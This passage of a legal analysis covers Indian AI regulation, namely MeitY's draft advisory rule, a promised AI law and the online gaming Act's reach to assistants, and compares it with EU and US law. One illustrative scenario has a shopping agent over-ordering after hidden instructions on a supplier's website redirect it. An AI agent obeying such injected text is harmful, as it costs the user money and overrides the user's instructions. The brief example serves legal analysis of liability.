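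A provider that thought such a letter was unlawful would have to challenge it in court. If it disobeyed in the meantime and lost, it would risk its safe harbour, so most providers would obey. The Internet Freedom Foundation warned of this over-compliance on the day MeitY published the draft (ThePrint, *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms’ compliance with advisories, SOPs*, 2026).

Other critics object to the loss of scrutiny. MeitY must lay rules before Parliament, but SFLC.in, a digital rights legal group, points out that it could issue binding advisories without doing so. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) similarly objects that companies would have to follow a range of executive documents to keep their immunity. Amnesty International (2026) sees the draft as the latest of several amendments that have given the executive more control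 over online content. MeitY describes the changes as "clarificatory and procedural". The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* rejects that description, and the critics are right on this point, because the draft would require companies to follow advisories that they may now ignore.

The draft could also be unlawful. Section 79 makes safe harbour depend on due diligence and on any other guidelines the government may "prescribe", which in the IT Act means prescribe by rules. MeitY's best defence is that it would prescribe rule 3(4) properly and the letters would only explain it. But Parliament told the ministry to make rules, and the ministry would be authorising itself to do much the same work by letter. A court might uphold the rule for letters that only explain the law and strike down any letter that added a duty.

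MeitY promised not to disclose the public's comments on the draft. On 22 August an official told Hindustan Times that the ministry might notify the rule on advisories, rule 3(4), separately from the rest of the package. There is no sign that it has done so, and as of early December 2026 the rule is still only a proposal.

### From voluntary guidelines to a promised statute

The India AI Governance Guidelines, which MeitY released in November 2025, are much softer. They are voluntary and set out seven principles, including trust, accountability and "innovation over restraint". They recommend that companies assess risks, publish information about their systems and give users a way to complain. At the time, the government held that India did not need a separate AI law because existing laws could deal with most of the risks.

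A provider faces no penalty for ignoring the Guidelines. Draft rule 3(4) would not automatically change that, because it would cover only guidelines that MeitY issues by written order to implement the IT Rules. MeitY could issue parts of the Guidelines as such an order, but a general principle like fairness would be difficult to connect to a particular rule.

The government changed its mind about an AI law within months. Aryan's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (2026) reports that in April 2026 officials expected the new AI Governance and Economic Group, which coordinates policy between ministries, to push for a single legal framework covering the developers of language models and chatbots. The framework would apply to every company offering AI tools in India. In June Vaishnaw said that the country's information technology law was much older than modern AI and that a new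 framework might be necessary. On 3 July Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026), but he would not give a date.

Press reports that month gave the first indication of what the law might cover. Outlook Business, drawing on two other newspapers, listed these questions:

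- who is liable for harm, and whether AI companies should have the same safe harbour as social networks
- how to regulate synthetic media
- what consent people must give for the use of their data, and who owns data that an AI system has processed
- how to deal with agents that plan tasks, use other software and act with little human supervision
- whether to let companies test AI under a regulator's eye in areas such as finance

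In the Calcutta case, Justice Kapur asked Parliament to answer the first question. The reports do not show which answer the government favours. One businessman interviewed by Outlook Business wanted liability split proportionately among developers, companies that deploy AI, and users, which is close to what the judge suggested.

The law needs to address agents separately because a user may never see an agent's action before the agent takes it. Suppose Farida, the pharmacist, tells her assistant to reorder stock, and it buys ten times too much from a supplier whose website contained hidden instructions to AI agents. Farida gave a lawful instruction, the model company did not choose the supplier, and the supplier will say that it only accepted an order. The IT Act has rules for deciding whose order it was, but none for dividing the loss.

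On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within thirty days. He said that regulating AI would require technical solutions as well as a law, and that industry would have to undertake the "bulk of these regulations", according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). He put safety first and described deepfakes as a nuisance that leads people into "believing wrong things", according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). The paper would also cover psychological risks, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month*. This could matter a good deal for assistants that people confide in, but the minister does not seem to have explained what he meant.

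By 23 October he was saying that the risks of AI now justified a law and that consultation would start in the coming weeks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The thirty days ended on 7 November without a paper. On 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the delay on advances in the most capable models, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The reason is believable, but it could justify waiting indefinitely, because the models will have advanced again by the time MeitY finishes a new draft.

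Before a consultation paper could lead to a law, MeitY would still have to read the responses and write a bill, and Parliament would have to pass it. Judging by two recent statutes, providers might then have months or years to prepare. The main duties in the DPDP Act will start almost four years after Parliament passed it, but the ban on online money games was in force within nine months of passing.

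## When does the online gaming law reach an AI assistant?

The ban on online money games affects an AI assistant mainly when the assistant pays for a bet or promotes a betting service. An assistant can explain how such games work, and its provider is unlikely to be liable for code that somebody else turns into a betting app. These conclusions rest on the wording of the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025, because no court appears to have applied it to an assistant yet. The Act and its Rules have been in force since 1 May 2026.

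### Three kinds of online game

*The Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025* (India Code, 2025) classifies games largely by what players pay and what they can win.

The law bans online money games, which include rummy for cash as well as roulette. The prize can be money or "other enrichment", and the stakes can be credits, coins or tokens if users buy them with money.

An online social game has no stakes, though the company may charge for access. A crossword app that costs 99 rupees a month is a social game.

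An e-sport is an organised contest of skill. The organiser may charge an entry fee and pay prize money, but nobody may bet on the result. The game must also be officially recognised under a separate sports law and registered with the gaming regulator. Nishith Desai Associates point out that the government has not yet set up the recognition process. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Overhaul of Online Gaming Laws in India Takes Effect* (2026) warns that until that process exists, a tournament with entry fees and cash prizes risks being treated as a money game.

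### The bans, the penalties and the regulator

| Ban | First offence | Later offences |
|---|---|---|
| Offering an online money game (section 5) | Up to 3 years in prison, a fine of up to 1 crore rupees, or both | 3 to 5 years and a fine of 1 to 2 crore |
| Advertising one (section 6) | Up to 2 years, a fine of up to 50 lakh rupees (5 million), or both | 2 to 3 years and a fine of 50 lakh to 1 crore |
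| Handling payments for one (section 7) | Up to 3 years, a fine of up to 1 crore, or both | 3 to 5 years and a fine of 1 to 2 crore |

None of these bans covers someone who merely plays.

Sections 5 to 7 also forbid aiding, abetting and inducing, but Parliament worded the penalties in section 9 more narrowly. They apply to a person who "offers" a money gaming service, "makes or causes to make" an advertisement, or "engages in" a payment. A company that only helped may therefore have broken a ban without being punishable under section 9. A prosecutor could instead use India's general criminal code, which punishes abetting crimes under other Acts, but would normally have to prove that the company meant to help.

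The regulator is the Online Gaming Authority of India, an office attached to MeitY. A MeitY official chairs it, and the remaining members come from five other ministries. It decides whether a particular game is a money game by looking at the fees, the expected winnings, the revenue model and whether players can cash in their rewards elsewhere. Each decision covers only one company's version of a game. The Authority can also issue directions to companies, and section 12 allows a penalty of up to 10 lakh (1 million) rupees for ignoring them. Police cyber cells handle criminal investigations.

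By 1 September 2026 the Authority had received 201 complaints and registered no games, according to Business Standard's *No online game registered under new law, 201 complaints received* (2026).

### The challenge in the Supreme Court

Gaming companies are challenging the Act in *Head Digital Works v Union of India* and related cases, which the Supreme Court took over from several High Courts. According to Nishith Desai Associates, the two main issues are that Indian courts have long treated games of skill as a legitimate business that the Constitution protects, and that the Constitution gives the states the power to regulate betting and gambling.

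On 5 August 2026 the Court agreed to hold a final hearing and told the parties to complete their written arguments, according to SahilOnline's *SC to hear pleas challenging new online gaming law*. The Act remains in force unless the Court rules against it.

A ruling on state laws has made the first argument harder to win. In May 2026 the Court upheld bans in Tamil Nadu and Karnataka, and in October it dismissed petitions asking it to reconsider, according to *Supreme Court of India Dismisses Junglee Games Review Petitions* (Tupikova, 2026). The Court based the states' power on "public order", which it held can include social and economic disturbances as well as riots, according to *Why Supreme Court Held State Laws Banning Online Gaming Are Traceable To ...* (Shrivastava, 2026).

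That reasoning may help the companies with their second argument. Public order is also a state subject, so the government will need another basis for Parliament's power, perhaps communications or trade between states. Even if the companies win, a provider would still have to follow the state bans.

### Does the provider have to know?

None of the three bans contains the word "knowingly". Indian courts usually presume that a crime requires a guilty mind unless the statute excludes it, but the Supreme Court has made exceptions, including for gold smuggling in *State of Maharashtra v M.H. George* (1964).

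The long prison terms are a good reason to apply the presumption here, but Section 11 is a reason not to. It lets a manager escape punishment by proving that she did not know about the company's offence or did everything she reasonably could to prevent it. The company has no such defence, which suggests that Parliament thought a company could be guilty even if the manager in charge knew nothing.

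A court will probably still require some knowledge before it convicts a provider over a single answer that nobody at the company foresaw. It is harder to predict how a court would treat a request that only the provider's software had read. A provider would struggle to plead ignorance if its logs showed that its assistant had recommended the same betting site ten thousand times.

### Five requests about gambling

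Suppose Vikram, a bus driver in Surat who follows cricket and plays cards, uses an AI assistant. In the table, "mental element" means what a prosecutor would have to prove about the provider's knowledge or intent.

| What the assistant does | Provision | Mental element | Who could be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the odds of a card game | None | None | Nobody |
| Recommends a betting site | Section 6 | Not stated; probably knowledge | The provider, and the site if it paid |
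| Carries a betting advertisement beside its answer | Section 6 | Not stated; probably knowledge | The advertiser and its agency; less clearly, the provider |
| Places a stake for him | Section 7 | Not stated; probably knowledge | The provider, the payment company and the bank |
| Writes code for a money game | Section 5 | Intent, if the provider only helped | Whoever launches the game; the provider only if it meant to help |

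In teen patti, a three-card game, 52 of the 22,100 possible hands are three of a kind, so the chance of getting one is 1 in 425. Telling Vikram this does not promote any game. It is probably lawful even if he is playing for money at the time, because section 5 forbids helping someone to offer a game but does not mention helping someone to play it.

Vikram asks where to bet on tonight's match, and the assistant names a site and praises its quick payouts. The Act takes its definition of an advertisement from the Consumer Protection Act, 2019, which includes endorsements made over the internet, paid or unpaid. Read literally, that definition covers the assistant's answer. The provider can reasonably argue that advertising means publicity and that a private answer to a question isn't publicity, but this argument would fail if the site paid the provider a commission for each new customer. If the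 assistant instead listed illegal sites and warned Vikram to avoid them, it would not be promoting them.

It is less clear whether the law covers an assistant that only links to a game. The Rules' definition of an online game service provider includes anyone who "makes available" a game. Dewan warns in *One game, many suspects* that this could cover search engines that display links to games, and the same reading would cover an assistant that searches the web. Nishith Desai Associates think the duties are meant for the companies that offer the games, which is the more natural reading. Assistants will probably find many such links. SahilOnline reports that a campaign group gave the Supreme Court a list of 2,000 apps that the group said still offered betting and gambling in India.

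The betting company clearly breaks section 6 with its advertisement. A provider that only displays the finished advertisement has a defence, because the section forbids involvement in "making" an advertisement or causing someone to make it. The provider loses that defence if its own model writes the advertisement or adapts it to Vikram's conversation.

The Authority can act even if the defence succeeds. JSA's *New gaming rules raise compliance heat for influencers, agencies and ad-tech intermediaries?* (2026) explains that rule 6(1)(d) lets the Authority issue directions to companies that distribute advertisements as well as those that create them. A provider that ignored such a direction would risk the penalty of up to 10 lakh rupees. The provider might plead safe harbour for a third party's advertisement, but section 18 gives the gaming law priority over any Act that conflicts with it.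 No court has decided whether safe harbour conflicts with the gaming law.

The risk is most serious when the assistant acts as Vikram's agent, as when he tells it to put 500 rupees on India to win and it makes the payment. Section 7 applies to banks, financial institutions and "any other person facilitating financial transactions or authorisation of funds". The provider could argue that this phrase covers only businesses similar to banks, since courts often read the general words at the end of a list that way. That argument is fairly good if the assistant opens the betting site and leaves Vikram to approve the payment himself, but weak if it stores his card and approves the payment for him, because it is then doing much the same thing as a digital wallet.

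The narrow wording of section 9 would not help the provider much either, because approving a payment comes close to "authorisation of funds". Police can make arrests under sections 5 and 7 without a warrant, and those arrested have no automatic right to bail.

The agent cannot commit the offence, because Indian law does not give software legal personality. The Act's definition of a person includes "every artificial juristic person", but that means a body with legal personality. Vikram has probably not committed the offence either, because he is paying for himself and not facilitating someone else's payment.

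Dewan doubts that payment companies, which process millions of transactions a day, could check the legal status of every game. An agent's provider has less of an excuse, because users often tell the agent what a payment is for. If Vikram only asks it to "top up my account" with an unfamiliar merchant, the agent should find out what the merchant sells before paying.

Vikram's cousin asks an AI assistant to code a rummy app that takes deposits and pays out cash. He breaks section 5 when he offers the game to players. The assistant's provider may have aided him, but section 9 punishes only the person who offers the service, so a prosecutor would probably have to prove intentional abetment. That would be difficult for code that shuffles cards, because a free game needs it too. It would be much easier if the provider's staff had signed a contract to build a deposit system for a company they knew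 ran betting sites.

Even if the cousin offered the app only in a country where it is legal, he could not count on that as a defence, because Section 5 is not limited to games for players in India.

### AI characters and helpers in permitted games

A studio in Hyderabad runs a free fantasy game with an AI innkeeper, using a model the studio rents from another company. The studio offers the game, so the gaming law's duties fall on the studio. It must have a procedure for complaints, including those about what the innkeeper says. A dissatisfied player can appeal to the Authority within 30 days, and then to MeitY's secretary.

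Most social games do not need registration. If the government required it for this kind of game, the studio would have to disclose its safety features when it applied. World Trade Scanner's *Online Gaming Rules 2026*, which reproduces a ministry press release, lists age checks, time limits, parental controls and counselling support among these features. The studio would have trouble defending its time limits if the innkeeper kept urging tired children to play one more round. From May 2027, the studio will also need parental consent to process the data of players under 18.

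The studio also has to control what the innkeeper gives away. If players buy coins, stake them on a riddle and can exchange their winnings for shopping vouchers, the Authority could decide that the studio is running a money game. A model that improvises prizes could therefore create a legal problem the designers didn't intend.

In an e-sport, only the players' skill may determine the result, so an AI assistant that suggests moves during a match could disqualify the game as an e-sport. Parliament complained in the Act's preamble about "bots and undisclosed agents" in money games, but no section requires a company to tell players of a permitted game that their opponent is an AI.

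The model company supplies a component and does not offer the game, so most of its duties come from its contract with the studio. Nishith Desai Associates note that the Authority can also demand information from companies that provide services to game operators.

If an assistant runs a game, its provider may become a game company. The Act defines an online game as any game played on a digital device and run as software over the internet. Twenty questions in a chat window fits that definition, so on a literal reading the provider would need a complaints procedure for it. Charging a subscription does not make the chat a money game, but a contest might be one if users stake message credits they have bought and the winner gets more credits.

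### What remains of the 2023 gaming rules

In April 2023 MeitY amended the IT Rules to cover online gaming intermediaries, which Linklaters describes as intermediaries that enable users to access online games. The ministry planned to let self-regulatory bodies approve games played for real money. The new duties would apply only once MeitY had designated at least three of these bodies, and it never designated any. Business Standard reports that MeitY, replying to an information request, said the gaming provisions "remained unenforceable". Parliament has since banned money games, so self-regulatory bodies can no longer approve them.

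Rule 3(1)(b), a more general part of the IT Rules, still requires intermediaries to try to keep material that encourages gambling off their services. This duty does not depend on the self-regulatory bodies. An assistant whose provider counts as an intermediary should therefore refuse to write a post urging a user's friends to bet on the cricket, even if the post names no betting site.

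## How do the EU and the US handle the same questions?

India is stricter than the EU and the US about minors and about how quickly most unlawful content must be removed. It is looser about personal data that people publish about themselves. Unlike the EU, it has no general rule that a chatbot must disclose that it is AI. All three are still working out who is legally responsible for what an assistant writes. A provider can offer much the same product everywhere if it changes a few settings by country.

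| Question | India | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for an assistant's output? | Probably the provider, on one provisional ruling | Probably the provider, on one temporary injunction in Germany | Unsettled; section 230 may not cover generated text |
| May a provider train on public personal data? | Yes, if the person published it or Indian law required publication (from May 2027) | Only with a lawful ground, usually legitimate interests | Mostly yes |
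| Who needs a parent's consent? | Everyone under 18 (from May 2027) | Under 13 to 16, depending on the country, if the provider relies on consent | Under 13 |
| Must a chatbot disclose that it is AI? | No general duty | Yes, unless it is obvious (since August 2026) | In some states |
| Must realistic synthetic media carry a label? | A visible or spoken label and metadata (since February 2026) | Hidden marks from the provider; a visible label from professional users | Depends on the state |
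| How fast must unlawful content come down? | Three hours after an order, two after some complaints | "Expeditiously"; one hour for terrorist content | 48 hours for intimate images; otherwise usually no deadline |
| How large are the penalties? | Fixed maximums (from May 2027), and loss of safe harbour | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover | A sum per violation, plus damages |

The EU's rules come mainly from three laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to personal data since 2018, the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online intermediaries, and the AI Act covers AI systems, and its duties start in stages. The US has no general federal statute on privacy or AI, so a provider's duties there depend heavily on the state.

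In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The part on AI has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It delays the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, or August 2028 if the AI is part of a regulated product like a medical device. The delay matters little to a general assistant. The amendments to the GDPR would matter more, but they are still only proposals.

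### Who answers for an assistant's words

Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act gives American online services a broader safe harbour than section 79 gives Indian ones. It stops courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The service has no due diligence rules to follow and usually keeps its protection even if it ignores a complaint. The exceptions include federal crimes and intellectual property.

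Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for information it was responsible for creating or developing, even "in part". If an assistant invents a fraud conviction for Dr Rao, the Pune dentist, the provider is the obvious party to treat as responsible for creating that information. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote section 230, have both said that it does not cover generative AI. The contrary argument is that a model only rearranges what other people wrote, but this is weak when no source mentions the conviction. No federal appeals court appears to have decided the point.

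Dr Rao could lose in the US even without section 230. In *Walters v OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, partly because ChatGPT warned users that it made mistakes and the journalist had not believed the claim. Dr Rao would have a better case because her patient did believe what the assistant said.

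Section 230 has also become less useful to companies that want to avoid a trial. Techdirt reports that on 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in a case against Meta that the section is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. A company that loses the argument early therefore can't appeal immediately. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), an Electronic Frontier Foundation article, calls the decision misguided because it makes unfounded suits harder to dismiss. The case was about social media, but the same would apply to an assistant's provider.

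Some claimants try to avoid section 230 by suing over the product and how the company sold it. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI's statements about its own product are not third-party information, so section 230 should be little help against the claim that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety. OpenAI says that its protections for young users lead the industry. A Florida pastor is also suing OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

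The EU's Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for what its users store if the host acts quickly once it knows the content is unlawful. A sufficiently clear complaint can give the host that knowledge, whereas in India only a court order or government notice does. Like India's protection, the EU's covers only information that other people provide.

In Germany, the Munich Regional Court has treated AI-written summaries as Google's own content, as Techdirt explains. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, though none of the cited web pages did. The court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims, and an order against repetition is also what Dr Rao most needs. The order is only a temporary injunction, so it is no more final than Justice Kapur's view of ChatGPT.

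The GDPR also lets people ask a company to correct inaccurate personal data about them, even if they have never used its service or given it anything. Dr Rao would have this right under the GDPR but will not have it under the DPDP Act. In its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the national data protection authorities, applies the duty of accuracy to a model's output as well as its training data.

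A new EU directive will soon give people physically injured by a defective assistant another claim. It treats software as a product, so they will not have to prove negligence. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it also covers medically recognised psychological harm, but not damage to reputation.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

IndiaMart failed to persuade the Calcutta High Court that ChatGPT works like a search engine, but the European Commission has accepted a narrower version of that argument. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to start assessing and reducing risks, including those to elections, minors and users' mental health, according to the Commission's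 *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the other available label, "platform", would have implied that a model's output is third-party material and so eligible for safe harbour. That would have helped OpenAI but not guaranteed it protection, because courts still decide whether safe harbour covers a particular answer.

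It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. Stan thinks it covers a request for a list of local candidates but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million Europeans who use ChatGPT's search function are only some of its users. But they think the chat function could be one of the "related systems" that the DSA also requires OpenAI to assess. That seems the better view when the model rewrites search results into an answer, since users never see the two functions separately. It is harder to apply to a long conversation about loneliness that involves no search.

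### Training on public personal data

Under the GDPR, a provider needs a lawful ground to scrape any personal data, even if the data is public. The usual ground is "legitimate interests", which India left out of its Act.

To rely on this ground, a company must meet three conditions. First, its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, and the EDPB accepts that developing a conversational assistant can qualify. Second, the processing must be necessary, so the company has to consider whether less personal data, or artificial data, would work as well. Third, the interests and rights of the people whose data is used must not outweigh the company's interest. This balance depends on how private the data is, what those people could reasonably expect, and what the company does to protect them.

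The guidelines give examples of when a company can and cannot rely on legitimate interests. A company that collects thousands of public voice recordings to build a voice generator, with no safeguards against misuse, cannot. A company building a text model generally can if it uses only freely accessible pages that people clearly made public themselves, respects copyright, limits what the model memorises, publishes its sources and helps people exercise their rights. An intermediate case is a forum whose owner blocks scraping. Its members cannot reasonably expect a company to train on their posts, which counts against the company.

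When applied to Meera, the schoolteacher in Nagpur whose details a crawler collected, the Indian Act and the GDPR are each stricter than the other in some respects. The Indian Act does not cover her public post about her diabetes at all. The GDPR treats the post as health data, which a company may not process without a special exception. Her post probably qualifies for the exception for data that a person has "manifestly" made public, but the company also needs a legitimate interest, and Meera can object.

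India is looser than the EU about what people publish about themselves but stricter about what others publish about them, such as her friend's photograph of her in a hospital bed. India's Act has no obvious ground that lets a commercial provider train on that photograph. The EDPB suggests a limited allowance, based on a 2019 judgment about search engines, for sensitive data that a company collects by accident. The company would have to filter out such data beforehand, delete what it finds, and stop its model from revealing the rest. A careful European provider might therefore lawfully train on a dataset that happened to include the photograph, while an Indian one could not.

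The European guidelines are only a draft. Companies could comment until 30 October 2026, according to Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping*. The article adds that a business can face enforcement for using another company's model without checking whether its developer trained it lawfully. That follows from the board's December 2024 opinion, which said that unlawful training can make later use of a model unlawful too. The opinion also said that a trained model is anonymous only if the chance of getting someone's data out of it is insignificant. The DPDP Act mentions neither point.

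The Digital Omnibus may give companies more legal certainty in the EU. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their negotiating position. Simmons & Simmons' *Data Protection Update* (2026) describes how a group of them had blocked it four months earlier. Under that position, the GDPR would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that companies already do this, though its legality has been disputed.

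White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states also want new safeguards for sensitive data in AI training and rejected a narrower definition of personal data. In *AI*, the Austrian privacy group noyb calls the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. That is exaggerated if the balancing test survives, but noyb is right that people rarely know about the scraping they would need to object to. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, so the rules have not changed yet.

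The US is the most permissive of the three. California's privacy law, one of the strongest in the country, excludes a broad range of information lawfully available to the public. American authors can still sue over copyright, but under US law Meera could not object to a model being trained on her blog merely because the blog is about her. California requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, as does the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, but India does not.

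### Minors

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires verifiable parental consent only for children under thirteen. It covers services directed at children, and other services only when the company actually knows a user is a child. India's section 9 will cover users under eighteen and has no knowledge requirement, so a provider that fails to detect a fifteen-year-old's lie about his age will be at risk in India but not under COPPA.

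The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, amended its rule in 2025, and companies had to comply with most of the changes by 22 April 2026. They now need separate consent before they disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the service cannot work without the disclosure. The FTC has said that training AI does not fall within that exception. Companies also need a written retention policy and cannot keep children's data indefinitely.

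The GDPR requires parental consent for children under sixteen but lets each country lower the age to thirteen. Germany has kept sixteen and Belgium chose thirteen. A provider that relies on a lawful ground other than consent may not need a parent's permission, though national contract law can still limit that option. In India, a provider will have no such alternative when the user is a child.

The DSA resembles India's law more closely, because it bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. But the ban does not cover search engines, so it seems not to apply to ChatGPT, which is now labelled as one. This could soon matter, since OpenAI has announced that it will carry advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe, as Vermeulen and Lemoine report. The GDPR and the new duty to reduce risks to minors would still limit how OpenAI targets those advertisements.

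California regulates how assistants talk with users more than how they handle users' data. Its companion chatbot law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers assistants that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. It exempts customer service bots and some voice assistants. The law probably covers a general assistant that remembers its users and talks to them like a friend, though the provider could argue that the assistant isn't meant for companionship.

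An operator must publish and follow a procedure for users who talk about suicide, which must include referring them to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps against sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue.

California's rules therefore address the danger to an unhappy teenager more directly than India's do. A seventeen-year-old in California can open an account by herself and get specific protection once she is talking to the assistant. In India she will need a parent's consent to open an account, but section 9 does not expressly require a crisis procedure or a break.

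Europe has a promising way for users to prove their age. The Commission has urged member states to offer an age verification app by the end of 2026, according to BCLP's *EMEA Data Privacy, Digital Regulation & AI* (2026). The app lets users prove they are above an age limit without giving their name or exact age. India's rule 10 allows tokens that could work similarly, but it uses them to check the parent.

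### Disclosing AI and marking its output

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are talking to AI, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Commission's July guidelines interpret this exception narrowly. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* explains that a notice buried in the terms of service is not enough, and that an agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. Indian law arguably requires an assistant to identify itself as AI on the phone, but no Indian rule clearly requires Farida's assistant to disclose anything when it emails a wholesaler. An EU provider would have to make sure the wholesaler knew he was dealing with AI.

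Some US states have partial versions of this duty. California's companion chatbot law requires a notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to give this notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours, for adults as well as minors.

Article 50 also requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic sound, images, video and text. The Omnibus gave systems already on the market in August until 2 December 2026 to comply. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) describes this delay as the one narrow exception to the new duties. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 50* requires the marks to be reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible". India qualifies its metadata requirement in the same way, but that requirement does not cover plain text.

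A voluntary code, which around 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, gives the details. Signatories must use at least two kinds of mark, such as signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because the Commission found that no single technique was good enough. Free-form text needs only one kind of mark, and text of fewer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, needs no watermark. The code also requires a detection tool that the public can normally use for free. By 2 February 2027, people should be able to check content without trying each company's detector in turn.

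The EU makes professional users of an AI system responsible for the visible label. An advertising agency that publishes a deepfake must label it, but the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that a private person posting one on social media is exempt. The AI Act would not require the student who wanted a picture of her chemistry teacher to label it, and would require the provider only to add hidden marks. India requires the provider to put a label where viewers will notice it. This rule is stricter for pictures and probably more effective, since most people who see a picture will never run it through a detector.

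India also requires assistants to refuse more requests than the EU does. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned "nudifiers", which make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems for generating child sexual abuse material. India prohibits such images too, along with deceptive depictions of real people in general. For example, an Indian provider must refuse to make a realistic video of a minister announcing a bank closure that never happened, whereas an agency that publishes such a video in Europe must label it. European countries may still use their own laws to punish the person who spreads it.

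American lawmakers have less freedom because the Constitution protects speech more strongly. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one under the First Amendment and the other because it conflicted with Section 230. California has had more success with a narrower law that requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to embed hidden information about a file's origin and offer users a visible label. The legislature postponed the law's effective date from January to August 2026.

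### Will federal law override the states?

Federal law may remove some of the California rules that providers prepare for. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal replacement.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have passed a replacement, so for now a provider has to treat the state laws as binding. Under the order, the draft should also leave child safety laws alone. California's rules for minors therefore look more likely to survive than its rules on training data and labels, although a court could still strike any of them down.

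### How quickly content must come down

The DSA sets no general deadline in hours for removing unlawful content. A host must act "expeditiously" once it knows the content is unlawful, which gives it time to consider a doubtful complaint. For terrorist content, a separate EU regulation gives hosts one hour after an official order. India's three-hour limit is longer, but it covers far more kinds of content, including defamation.

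Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. India allows two hours. The Act covers services that mainly host what users post, so it probably does not cover a stand-alone assistant. Federal law sets no deadline for removing most other unlawful posts, because section 230 protects platforms whether or not they remove them.

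The EU gives users more protection than India does when their posts are removed. A host must normally tell the user why it removed a post, and large platforms must offer an appeal. Indian users gained a right to see government notices only through the High Court ruling of October 2026. A provider that applied India's deadlines worldwide would still have to follow the EU procedures, and it would make more mistakes because it would have less time to consider each complaint.

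### Penalties and who imposes them

European fines grow with the company. Suppose a provider has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion.

| Law | Maximum share of turnover | Maximum fine for this provider |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, transparency duties | 3% | €600 million |
| GDPR, most serious breaches | 4% | €800 million |
| DSA | 6% | €1.2 billion |
| AI Act, banned practices | 7% | €1.4 billion |

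India's highest data protection penalty, 250 crore rupees, is the same for a start-up as for the largest provider. It would be less than 5% of the smallest figure in the table.

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its AI Office takes over when one company provides both the model and the assistant, or when the assistant is part of a very large platform or search engine. Goodwin describes the office's power more broadly, as covering all systems built on general-purpose models. Under the Commission's narrower condition, the AI Office would supervise ChatGPT, while a national authority would supervise a bank's assistant built on another company's model.

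US penalties add up because they apply to each violation. The FTC can seek a little over $53,000 per violation of COPPA, and a single product can violate it thousands of times. Under California's companion chatbot law, an injured user can claim at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal costs. India's Data Protection Board will be able to fine a provider but not compensate anyone, so users in India have much less reason to bring a case.

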